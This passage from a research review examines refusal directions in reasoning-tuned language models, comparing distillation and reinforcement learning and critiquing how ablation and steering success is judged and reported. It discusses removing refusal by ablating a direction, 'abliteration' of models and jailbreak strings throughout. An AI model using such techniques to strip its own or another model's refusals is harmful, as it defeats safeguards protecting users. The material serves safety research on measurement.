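Size can make a large difference to safety even when the training route stays the same. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four small Qwen3 models with harmful requests. With thinking off, the share of unsafe answers was 47.1% at 0.6 billion parameters and 18.3% at 8 billion. Turning thinking on added between 1.7 and 9.1 percentage points, much less than the gap between the smallest and largest models. (The 4 and 8 billion models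 ran with compressed weights, which may account for some of that gap.)

The strongest alternative explanation is safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to compare requests with written policies in its chain of thought, and its printed refusals do this step by step. Reasoning this way could make the outcome form gradually, whether the model learned it from rewards or from imitation. GPT-OSS-20B is also a mixture-of-experts model from another developer, with different training data. One model of each kind is too few to separate these factors.

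Such differences matter less when both kinds of model show the same result. Ablation lowered refusal in both the distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, so that part of the original finding doesn't seem specific to either training route.

### Closer comparisons

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B would make a better pair, because they have the same size and architecture and are both based on Qwen2.5-32B. But the largest distilled DeepSeek model that Yin and colleagues tested alongside QwQ has 14 billion parameters, and Alibaba has published little about QwQ's training.

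DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B may offer a cleaner comparison with the DeepSeek student. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this reinforcement-learning-trained model with a student of DeepSeek-R1 that has the same base model. Their average accuracy over three evaluations was similar, at 93.6% and 91.4%. The comparison covers only reasoning. If DAPO's rewards came only from reasoning problems, the model might rarely refuse requests, leaving no refusal mechanism to compare.

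Comparing sizes within Qwen3 doesn't isolate the route either, because the route changes along with the size.

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is more useful because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a line of reasoning models, Think, and a line of chat models, Instruct, which both go through fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. In a third line, RL-Zero, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Latif and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints gave unsafe final answers on two benchmarks of harmful requests.

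| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |

The fine-tuned Think checkpoint is close to a distilled model, and the final Think checkpoint is an RL-trained model with the same base, size and earlier training. Their unsafe rates differ by no more than 1.5 points. Think is less safe than Instruct, but the gap was larger after fine-tuning (5.9 and 9.0 points on the two benchmarks) than at the end of training (3.7 and 5.6 points), so reinforcement learning doesn't explain why Think is less safe. Latif and colleagues rightly warn that the gap doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because Think and Instruct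 also differ in data and objectives.

Comparing stages within one line avoids that problem, but preference optimisation comes between the two Think checkpoints in the table. Preference optimisation raised the unsafe rate in both lines, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, so the two effects may partly cancel. The best baseline for measuring the effect of reinforcement learning is the checkpoint immediately before it.

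Models trained with reinforcement learning also vary too much to treat as one category. The RL-Zero models' unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the version trained on instruction following to 55.7% for the version trained on general data, though a model can have a low unsafe rate without refusing.

Unsafe rates don't show whether refusal still depends on the same direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) tested this in a line of OLMo chat models. The base model rarely refused, so ablation had almost no effect. After fine-tuning, ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals, with a larger effect at later checkpoints. The directions after fine-tuning and after each later stage were closely aligned with the final model's. Cosine similarity is informative here because the checkpoints descend from the same base model. Preference optimisation and reinforcement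 learning thus largely preserved the direction that refusal depended on after fine-tuning. Longer reinforcement learning on chains of thought might change it more.

*Entertain, then Cancel* reports a similar result outside safety. It tested a matched pair of versions of MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, one after fine-tuning and one after reinforcement learning. Thinking made the fine-tuned version 60.3 percentage points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all", and the reinforcement-learning version 44.9 points less likely, with overlapping confidence intervals. Since the fine-tuned version also showed the effect, reinforcement learning did not create it.

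In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between training methods. They compared ordinary chat models with models made by reinforcement learning, by distillation and by fine-tuning on reasoning traces. On harmless ethical questions, the chat models refused 0.5% of the time, the RL-trained models 15.8%, the distilled models 32.0% and the fine-tuned models 82.7%.

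These groups overlap too much to separate the effects of the two training methods. Kini and colleagues measure drift from the chat model in a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models. The RL-trained model in that set, DeepScaleR, started from DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, and the fine-tuned model, s1.1, was trained on R1's chains of thought. All three reasoning models in the set were therefore trained on R1's outputs, either directly or through their starting point. Comparing DeepScaleR with the distilled model it started from would be more useful, because they differ only in the added reinforcement learning.

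### The base model's direction or the teacher's habits

A distilled model could have kept a refusal direction only if the model it was trained from already had one. Yamaguchi and colleagues say the distilled Llama model was trained from Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without chat training. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the chat version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as its base. DeepSeek's model card lists Llama-3.1-8B. The distilled model therefore never had Meta's refusal training and probably had no functional refusal direction to keep. It could still have inherited the distinction between harmful and harmless text that Arditi and colleagues found in base models.

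Zhang and colleagues compared six DeepSeek students with the corresponding chat models on risky questions in Chinese. The students' refusal rates differed from the chat models' by −4.5 to +2.6 percentage points. In the Llama 8B pair, the chat model refused 60.7% of the questions and the student refused 59.4%. The student more likely learned this refusal rate from R1's samples than inherited it from the chat model.

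Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, found that distilled models inherit the way their teachers explore and check solutions, though only on mathematics and puzzles. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) adds a control for refusal by comparing small models trained on a teacher's answers with models trained on human answers to the same prompts, using the same recipe. The distilled models preserved fewer of a reference model's particular refusals. In one setting, they preserved no more than resampling the reference model did. Distillation can therefore change which requests a model refuses even when the overall refusal rate looks stable.

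However, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's safe responses made some students easier to jailbreak. When the training set contained only simple refusals, jailbreak success still rose by 7.0 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B, but fell by 1.7 points in Qwen3-8B and 6.7 points in Llama-3-8B. The effect evidently depends on both the student and the choice of examples.

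Pretraining and the teacher's samples probably both contribute. Pretraining may supply a direction for harm, while the samples determine when it leads to a refusal and how the chain of thought reaches that refusal. Researchers could test pretraining's contribution by taking the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ablating it in the distilled Llama model, since both descend from the same base model. They can't do this with R1's direction, because R1's coordinates are unrelated to the distilled model's. To test the teacher's influence, they could find requests that R1 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct treat differently and check which of the two the distilled model follows.

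*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a more controlled test of the teacher's influence. The researchers steer a teacher to refuse less, collect its answers to harmless prompts, train students on those answers and test the students on harmful requests. The transfer ratio is 0 if none of the change in the teacher reaches the student and 1 if all of it does. Because the prompts and the student's starting point stay the same, any difference between students must come from the teacher's answers or from chance in training.

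### Separating route from safety training

A result on the DeepSeek students alone supports a claim about models fine-tuned on R1's samples, but not about reasoning models in general or even distilled models, since Qwen3-8B was distilled from a different teacher by a different method. Testing a second DeepSeek student adds less than testing an unrelated model would, because the two students share a teacher. A result on GPT-OSS-20B alone is equally narrow, because it may depend on deliberative alignment.

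An experiment that separates the explanations would vary the route and the safety training independently. Existing models roughly fill the four conditions.

| Route | No added safety training | Added safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B | The safety-tuned version of it from Zhang and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-20B |

The published comparison is between the distilled Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, which differ in both training method and safety training. Testing four models, one for each combination, would help separate the two factors. If imitation makes the first sentence decisive, the outcome should settle early in both imitation-only models and later in both RL-trained ones. If safety training produces the gradual pattern, that pattern should appear in the two models with added safety training, regardless of training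 method.

In a controlled comparison, researchers would train all four models from the same base model, on the same reasoning problems and to similar accuracy, with several random seeds per condition. They would then count the sentences each model writes before the outcome settles, and ablate each model's refusal direction. They would also need safety examples that teach the same policies in distillation and reinforcement learning, since different examples could produce different behavior.

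Two parts of this experiment need no new training. Zhang and colleagues made their safety-tuned model by fine-tuning DeepSeek's student on about 50,000 safety and reasoning examples, so comparing the two models with sentence-level resampling would show what the extra training changes. Running the same test on Olmo 3 Think immediately before and after reinforcement learning would isolate the effect of that stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence-level experiments took only about 50 hours on a single data-centre GPU.

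## How success is measured

A comparison between two models is misleading if researchers measure success differently in each, even when the models are well matched. Depending on the measure, the same outputs can look like a successful or a failed replication.

### Ablation rates and addition rates

Ablation tests whether a direction is necessary for a model to refuse, and addition tests whether it is sufficient. The ablation rate is usually the share of harmful prompts that the model answers after ablation, while the addition rate is usually the share of harmless prompts that it refuses after addition. Because the two rates measure different things, 90% for ablation and 60% for addition wouldn't show that the direction is more necessary than sufficient.

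Addition also depends on a strength that the experimenter chooses. Suppose the toy model from the first section refuses whenever a prompt's component along the refusal direction is above 5.3. Harmless prompts C and D have components of 3.0 and 2.6. Adding 2 units of the direction causes no refusals, adding 2.5 makes the model refuse only C, and adding 3 makes it refuse both, so the success rate is 0%, 50% or 100% depending on the strength. Ablation has no such setting because it always reduces the component to zero. Subtraction, like ablation, tests whether the direction is needed, but it still requires a strength.

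Real models can respond less predictably than this. When Marbut and colleagues steered mixture-of-experts models with directions from single experts, success did not rise steadily with steering strength, and they warn that a strength they didn't try might have worked better. A low addition rate may therefore mean only that researchers chose the wrong strength, and a high one may be due to chance if they tuned the strength on the test prompts.

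In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing one strength per method on separate calibration data and using it in every later test. When several strengths score about the same, they prefer one in a stable region over an isolated peak. On multiple-choice questions about refusal, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat at the chosen strength, with a vector computed from the difference between contrasting examples, raised accuracy on the target answers from 66% to 78%. The effect is modest, though picking an option is a much narrower task than writing a refusal.

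### Eight judges, one set of outputs

The choice of judge can affect measured success as much as the intervention does. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 2,080 responses from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Half came from models with the refusal direction ablated, and half from an attack that adds an optimised string to the request. The judges were a keyword list, three safety classifiers and four prompts for GPT-4o, all taken from published work.

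Every judge rated ablation far more effective than the string, so the broad result does not depend on the judge. But in Llama-3 the gap between ablation and the string ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. Changing only the judge could make the effect in a replication a third smaller than in the original, which could look like a partial failure.

Small differences between models can reverse when the classifier changes. For the string attack, one classifier counted 4.4% of Llama-2's responses as successes and 1.9% of Llama-3's, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Human labels showed little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%). The moderation tool scored each response without its request, and it flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate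 was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

Wan and colleagues had human labels only for the string attack, all from one annotator, so their study can't show which judge is most accurate on ablated models. They also reviewed 76 papers on attacks of this kind and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

### Keyword lists

The original refusal experiment counted stock phrases, which works well for chat models that nearly always refuse in the same words, but less well for reasoning models. Yang and colleagues hand-labelled 50 responses to harmful instructions and compared a keyword list with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, for use on their distilled Llama model. The list caught 36% of refusals and the classifier 84%. The accuracy figures imply 25 refusals and 25 compliant responses, so the list found nine refusals and the classifier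 21. With so few responses, the 95% intervals are wide (about 20% to 56% and 65% to 94%), but they don't overlap.

These errors shrink a real effect. Let s be the share of refusals that a judge detects, f the share of compliant responses that it wrongly labels as refusals, and t the true refusal rate. Then

measured refusal rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

If a judge's true-positive rate s and false-positive rate f are the same before and after ablation, the measured drop in refusals is (s − f) times the true drop. The keyword list has s = 0.36 and f = 0, and the classifier has s = 0.84 and f = 0.12. If ablation cut the true refusal rate from 95% to 5%, the measured drop would be 32 points with the keyword list and 65 with the classifier. A perfect replication would therefore fail the effect-size criterion with either judge.

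The correction assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same from one set of responses to another, but they do change. In the main experiment, the classifier labelled all 100 of the distilled model's unsteered responses as refusals. With a detection rate of 84%, it should have missed about 16 of them even if every one was a refusal, so the hand-labelled sample was probably harder to judge.

Editing a model also changes the errors made in scoring its refusals. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared a keyword list with the classifier WildGuard on 42 models edited to refuse less. In the first 100 tokens, the list's average refusal rate was within half a percentage point of the classifier's. For individual models, the list's rate was sometimes higher and sometimes lower, with an average difference of 7 points. Agreement on single responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (1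 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.73 for the unedited models and 0.39 for the edited ones when the list covered the whole response.

Over whole responses, the keyword list also counted 8.4 points more refusals than the classifier, whereas it had counted too few in the distilled model. Young attributes the excess to warnings late in long answers, which contain refusal phrases even though the model has complied. A keyword list can therefore undercount refusals in one model and overcount them in another, and no fixed correction would fix both errors. Young had no human labels, so even the close match on average shows only that two imperfect measures agree, not that they are accurate.

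### Checking judges against people

Model-based judges do better, but their errors are often mostly in one direction. Besides the studies by Yang and colleagues and by Marbut and colleagues, two others give enough detail to count the errors in each direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) covers models with unusual architectures, and *SARSteer* (2025) steers refusal in models that accept audio.

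| Study | Responses labelled by people | Agreement | Judge alone saw a success | People alone saw a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 50 | 86% | 4 | 3 |
| Marbut and colleagues | About 750 | 85% | 70 | 45 |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | 95% | 5 | 0 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 91% | 43 | 3 |

"Success" here means a compliant or unsafe response. In all four studies, the judge overcounted successes, by 2 to 8 percentage points of the sample. A judge's overall agreement with people is a poor guide to this bias. The judge in *SARSteer* agreed with people more often than the one in Marbut and colleagues' study, but it distorted the success rate more (8 points against about 3) because few of its false successes were offset by missed ones.

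Marbut and colleagues' data suggest that the bias affects the ablated model more than the unmodified one. Their judge sorted responses into refusals, full responses and a third class for text that is neither, such as garbled or evasive output. It wrongly counted 56 of the 147 outputs that people put in the third class as full responses, compared with 14 of the 216 that people called refusals. Unmodified models produced almost no outputs in the third class, so most of the overcounting happened after the intervention and made steering look more effective than it was.

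Marbut and colleagues also had the judge classify 1,200 responses three times, and it gave the same label each time in 96–100% of cases. This rules out much random variation, but not consistent mistakes. Refusal seems to be hard for judges in general to classify. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that people and model-based judges disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 3% of tasks and about refusal in 8%.

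### What the judge reads

Researchers testing a reasoning model also have to decide whether the judge reads the chain of thought. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave their judge only the prompt and the final answer. This works for testing whether refusal depends on a direction, because a model refuses in its answer. To test whether the model produced anything harmful, the judge also needs to read the chain of thought, which can contain dangerous detail even if the model then refuses.

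Judging the reasoning chain and the final answer together makes a reasoning model look less safe, as Jiang and colleagues found with distilled models. Applying a keyword list to the whole output can make the model look safer, because a chain that considers declining and then complies still contains stock refusal phrases. If one study judges the chain and another doesn't, a difference between their refusal rates may come entirely from the scoring.

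### The StrongREJECT score

Many studies report a score instead of a yes-or-no label. StrongREJECT, the judge that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, asks a language model three questions about a response: whether it refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no), how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two get ratings from 1 to 5, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

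Suppose the judge finds no refusal and rates a response 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These ratings become 0.75 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

An average score is therefore not a compliance rate. A mean of 0.5 could come from a model that refuses half the time and complies fully otherwise, or from one that always gives a vague, half-useful answer. Only the first clearly has a working refusal mechanism. Turning scores back into labels can also misclassify weak answers as refusals. A response rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.375, just under Yamaguchi and colleagues' cutoff of 0.4, so a prompt that always gets such responses counts as refused even though the judge labels none of them a refusal.

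The model used as the judge can also vary. To save money, Yamaguchi and colleagues replaced the default, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-OSS-20B, which is also one of the four models they tested. They compared the two judges on 200 responses and found that the score distributions differed slightly, which they considered acceptable because they used one judge throughout. That is reasonable within their study, but changing the judge makes comparisons with other StrongREJECT results less exact. They report no check against human labels.

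### Outputs that never finish

A reasoning model can run out of tokens before it answers, and the experimenter still has to score that output. In most of Yamaguchi and colleagues' conditions, the choice of score hardly matters because fewer than 5% of outputs were unfinished. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B with the direction from the end of the prompt ablated, where 39.9% of outputs never finished, up from 2.4% before the intervention. Some chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish.

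Yamaguchi and colleagues scored unfinished outputs as 0, which gave a mean of 0.562. The 60.1% of outputs that were finished account for that whole total, so their mean is 0.562 / 0.601, or about 0.94. Both means are correct, but the one that includes unfinished outputs suggests a weak effect, while the one that excludes them suggests a nearly complete loss of refusal.

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
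| How compliant is the average output, if no answer counts as 0? | 0.562 |
| How compliant is the model when it does answer? | About 0.94 |
| How compliant would it be if every output finished? | Between 0.56 and 0.96 |
| Does the ablation disrupt generation? | Unfinished outputs rise from 2.4% to 39.9% |

The low end of the range in the third row gives every unfinished output the lowest possible score, and the high end gives every one the highest. The mean among finished outputs isn't enough on its own, because the prompts that send the model into a loop may also be the ones it would have refused. A higher token limit would narrow the range if some unfinished outputs were just long, but it wouldn't help with endless loops.

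The finished outputs strongly support the claim that removing a direction stops refusal, and they are better evidence on that question than the unfinished ones. The unfinished outputs are clear evidence against the separate claim that ablation barely affects anything else. Scoring unfinished outputs as 0 hides both results by combining them into one mediocre number.

Whether unfinished outputs count as 0 or are excluded also affects the comparison between directions. On GPT-OSS-20B, the end-of-prompt direction looks only slightly better than the chain-of-thought direction when unfinished outputs count as 0, with a mean of 0.562 against 0.519. It looks far better among finished outputs, with 0.94 against 0.54. The chain-of-thought mean changes little because only 4.1% of that direction's outputs were unfinished.

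A keyword list would instead count an output with no answer as a success, because the output contains no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, ablation would have ended nearly all refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, and a researcher comparing the result with the original keyword counts would report a successful replication.

Marbut and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting three classes of response. In one condition, steering GPT-OSS-20B with a single expert's direction cut refusals to 3% of outputs, but only 38% were full responses and 59% were neither. The success rate would be 97% if success meant not refusing, but 38% if it meant complying.

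### Starting rates and repeated samples

The refusal rate after ablation means little without the rate before it. On Yamaguchi and colleagues' 487 held-out prompts, ablating the direction from the chain of thought left similar refusal rates in GPT-OSS-20B (3.5%) and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model (3.9%). But GPT-OSS-20B started at 93.4% and the distilled model at 29.8%. The drops are 90 and 26 percentage points, so the effect looks more than three times as large in GPT-OSS-20B. As shares of the original refusals, the drops are much closer, at 96% and 87%.

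The share of refusals removed is usually the fairer comparison, because a model can't lose refusals it never had. But it doesn't make the models equivalent. If a model refuses only the most blatant requests, its few refusals may be harder to remove than a stricter model's average refusal. Young also reports the share of prompts refused by the unedited model that the edited one still refuses. This measure shows when refusals have been lost on some prompts, even if new refusals on others keep the overall rate steady. Young also subtracted the difference between two models' starting rates from the difference after editing. In three of 21 comparisons, the result had one sign in percentage points and the opposite sign in log-odds, so even the direction of an adjusted effect can depend on the scale.

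The number of samples per prompt changes what a success rate measures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. Comparing a single-sample rate with a best-of-several rate fails the first condition, like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

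If a model complies with probability p on a prompt, the chance of at least one compliant response in k independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying with any given prompt each time it responds. Its success rate is 10% if every response is counted separately, but 93% if a prompt counts as a success when at least one of 25 responses complies. A model that always complies with one prompt in ten and never with the rest scores 10% on both measures.

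Averages can also hide the effect of decoding settings. On 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, left the average success rate mostly flat except at the highest values, but changed the success rates of individual prompts a great deal. Greedy output gives no estimate of these rates, so a study that uses it can be compared with a sampled study only if one of them uses both decoding methods.

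### Selection on the test prompts

Choosing the best of many layers on the test prompts inflates a success rate just as it inflates a probe's accuracy. If 32 independent layers all had a true success rate of 40%, the best of them would reach about 50% on 100 prompts. This bias probably affects Yang and colleagues' figures. It may also affect those of Yamaguchi and colleagues, who don't say whether the prompts they used to choose layers overlapped with the 24 in their main test. The bias could easily change the order of two directions with similar success rates.

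Using separate prompts for selection removes this bias but not the random variation in the search. Young repeated ten automated searches with a different random seed, on the same models with the same methods. Three of the repeats also used a different batch size. The refusal rate on held-out prompts changed significantly in all ten, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. If each model is searched only once, a 10-point gap between a chat model and a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. A fixed procedure with no random search would vary less, but an automated search needs to be run at least twice.

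### Controls

A control direction shows how much of the effect any comparable disturbance would produce, but it helps only if the study is large enough. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports one test in which human raters saw the intended effect in 2 of 14 outputs (14.3%) with the intervention and 1 of 15 (6.7%) with a random one, and sensibly calls the result undecided.

Some random controls are also harder to beat than others. A random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is easy to beat, as explained earlier. Marbut and colleagues used a more demanding control in their test of experts that respond to harmful prompts. Their control directions came from randomly chosen experts but went through the same calculation and first round of selection as the directions from the experts of interest. In Mixtral with no system prompt, the best control direction produced compliance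 on 72% of a small set of test prompts, compared with 84% for the best direction from the experts of interest. The averages were almost equal, at 23% and 25%.

The chosen Mixtral experts would probably have looked special if the only control had been a random vector. For a reasoning model, the equivalent of the stricter Mixtral control would be a direction between two harmless topics, taken from the same tokens and found with the same search over the same number of candidates as the direction being tested.

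### Capability loss and first-token divergence

Researchers often use the KL divergence used in the original selection rule as a quick substitute for capability tests, but it measures only the first token of the answer. If ablation gives each token a 0.1% chance of a serious error, the first token is almost always fine, but a 2,000-token chain has an 86% chance of containing at least one such error.

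Young's results show that the substitute fails in practice, even with short answers. All the selected models had to stay below the same limit on first-token divergence. Across 56 modified models, this divergence was essentially uncorrelated with the change in capability scores (correlation −0.03, interval −0.29 to 0.24). The two largest losses occurred in models that met the limit. One of these models, an edited Gemma, lost an average of 21 points over five benchmarks and 53 points on a programming test.

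A measure over the whole answer did better. Young took the unmodified model's own answers to harmless prompts, gave them token by token to each modified model, and calculated how much less probable they had become:

average over tokens of [log p(token, unmodified) − log p(token, modified)]

This divergence correlated with capability change at −0.48, so larger divergence tended to go with larger capability losses. The correlation is only moderate, and measuring divergence doesn't replace running the benchmarks. The measure also can't detect when a modified reasoning model's chain of thought goes wrong because of its own earlier mistakes, since the modified model is always given the unmodified model's text. Young ran every test with reasoning disabled, and capability loss over long chains of thought could be worse.

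Studies need to measure capabilities on tasks that make the model think at length, using the same intervention at the same strength as in the refusal test. If a study uses a higher strength for refusal than for capabilities, the two scores come from differently modified models.

### The numbers that make two studies comparable

Wan and colleagues recommend that studies state what they count as harmful, publish the judge's prompt, version and cutoff, and consider using more than one judge. Young also recommends repeating searches, drawing prompts from several sources, and having people label a random sample of the cases on which judges disagree. Labeling a hundred such cases would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 percentage points. A test of a refusal finding on a new class of model needs at least the following numbers.

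| What to report | Why the comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Refusals, full answers, other answers and unfinished outputs, before and after the intervention | Readers can calculate every success rate discussed above |
| The same counts for a control direction from the same search | It separates the effect of the direction from general disruption |
| Number of prompts, how many the unmodified model refused, and how the researchers chose them | A rate on consistently refused prompts differs from a rate on all prompts |
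| Samples per prompt, decoding settings and token limit | They determine what the rate estimates and how many outputs go unfinished |
| The judge's errors in each direction, counted separately on modified and unmodified outputs, and whether it read the chain of thought | A change in the judge's errors can look like a change in refusal |
| Number of layers, positions and strengths tried, the strength used, and the result of a second search if the search is random | They show how much of the best result could be luck |
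| Capability scores with thinking on, before and after, at the same strength | First-token divergence can miss large losses |

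## Surveys across model families

Even a study that reports all of these numbers covers only the models it tested, and researchers tend to test the same few. Some studies have run one protocol on many models. Their results vary enough between models that success in one or two does not reliably predict success in another.

### Which models researchers study

In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles studied how scientific papers from 2019 to 2024 used eight groups of open models. For each group, they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that name it in the title or abstract, and kept those that needed the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They found 258 uses, counting a paper twice if it used models from two groups.

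| Models | Uses that needed the weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-3 (Meta) | 108 | 42% |
| Mistral (Mistral AI) | 66 | 26% |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 49 | 19% |
| Qwen and Qwen-1.5 (Alibaba) | 17 | 7% |
| Falcon (TII) | 12 | 5% |
| Phi-3 (Microsoft) | 6 | 2% |

The limit of 100 papers per group hides some of the difference between popular and very popular models. The figures also cover all kinds of research, and only about 27% of the papers examined a model's internals.

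*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) found even more concentration in the models used for representation engineering (reading and editing a model's activations). In its data, which run up to August 2024, eight of the ten most used models were Llama models or derived from them, and nine of the ten had 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The main reason is access, because nobody can ablate a direction without control over the activations. Size also matters. Most of the models that Miller and colleagues reviewed have 7 to 70 billion parameters, so they can run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Existing software probably narrows the choice further. For example, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an interpretability study on GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, then extended it to Llama 3.1 8B.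 All three models came from TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, and using a model it doesn't support would take more engineering.

Using familiar models makes results easier to compare, but researchers can easily mistake a peculiarity of Llama for a property of language models. Published success rates can't correct this mistake. The representation engineering survey counted ten experiments that succeeded in steering refusal and one that failed, with the caveat that failed experiments are less likely to be published. A survey across model families that reports every model tested gives a much better idea of how often a method works.

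### Three steering methods on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods that earlier studies had tried on only a few models. None targets refusal, but two insert vectors into the activations, as refusal experiments do.

The third, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's probabilities for the next token with those implied by an earlier layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen most. The original study reported results only for Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models and tuned the settings for each. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% in Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy didn't change in five models, and it fell by 2 to 5 percentage points in the other three. On FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, Llama 1 gained 5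 points, Pythia lost 3, and no other model changed by more than 1.

Some of the original gain came from a scoring mistake. The original study treated unnormalised scores as log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers. Correcting this reduced Llama 1's gain on one TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

DoLa assumes that factual knowledge emerges gradually across the layers, so that an earlier layer provides a useful contrast. But Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers became probable at the same layer, so an earlier layer gives little information about which answer is correct.

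The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model shown several countries paired with their capitals can usually give the capital of the next country. In both methods, researchers extract a vector from the model's activations on prompts with examples, then use it on a prompt without any. They add a function vector, which is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, to the residual stream. A task vector instead replaces the residual-stream vector at one layer.

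Da Silva and colleagues tried these methods on 11 tasks, such as translation and antonyms, in up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They compared the resulting accuracy with each model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that reached each fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
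|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The tuned results are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues report only the best setting from a large search. They tried every layer, eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, which makes 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers. Each task also had only 50 test pairs for function vectors. Even with this tuning, 24% of model and task combinations didn't reach half the accuracy that examples gave.

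Tuning still raised the share reaching 90% from 20% to 52%. A study that kept the default settings would therefore have counted many failures that a better search could fix. But no search fixed all of them, and some models responded poorly at every layer.

The mechanism also seems to be less localised in some models. In GPT-J, the model used in the original work, performance levelled off after about ten attention heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals needed 128 heads to work, and performance kept improving up to 512, half of all the model's heads. Post-training made function vectors more effective on average but task vectors less effective. Since a change of training can affect two similar methods in opposite ways, there is good reason to test reasoning models directly.

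Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the variation. They compared features such as the number of layers, the type of attention and the vocabulary size, and found no clear pattern. Gemma 2 9B, which was trained by distillation, behaved very differently from the rest, but one model is not enough evidence that distillation was the cause. They also suspected a second stage of pretraining on better data, but they could test this only on OLMo, whose checkpoints showed no significant difference between the stages.

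The paper counts 14 model families, but it treats Llama 1, 2, 3.1 and 3.2 as four of them. Grouping models by developer and lineage gives about nine. Separating the Llama versions is still useful because a method that works on one version may not work on its successors. DoLa, for example, clearly helped Llama 1 but did little for Llama 2 or Llama 3.

A survey of many models still needs to test many behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found it unreliable for many of the behaviours. Steering worked better when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction.

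### Five pairs of older and newer releases

Young's study measures how much refusal remains after models are edited using a refusal direction. It compares an older and a newer release in each of five pairs, using the same protocol and 972 harmful prompts that were not used to make the edits. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Release pair | Before editing | After editing, all prompts | After editing, public benchmarks | After editing, malicious-code requests |
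|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +11.0 | +9.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −6.8 | +49.3 |
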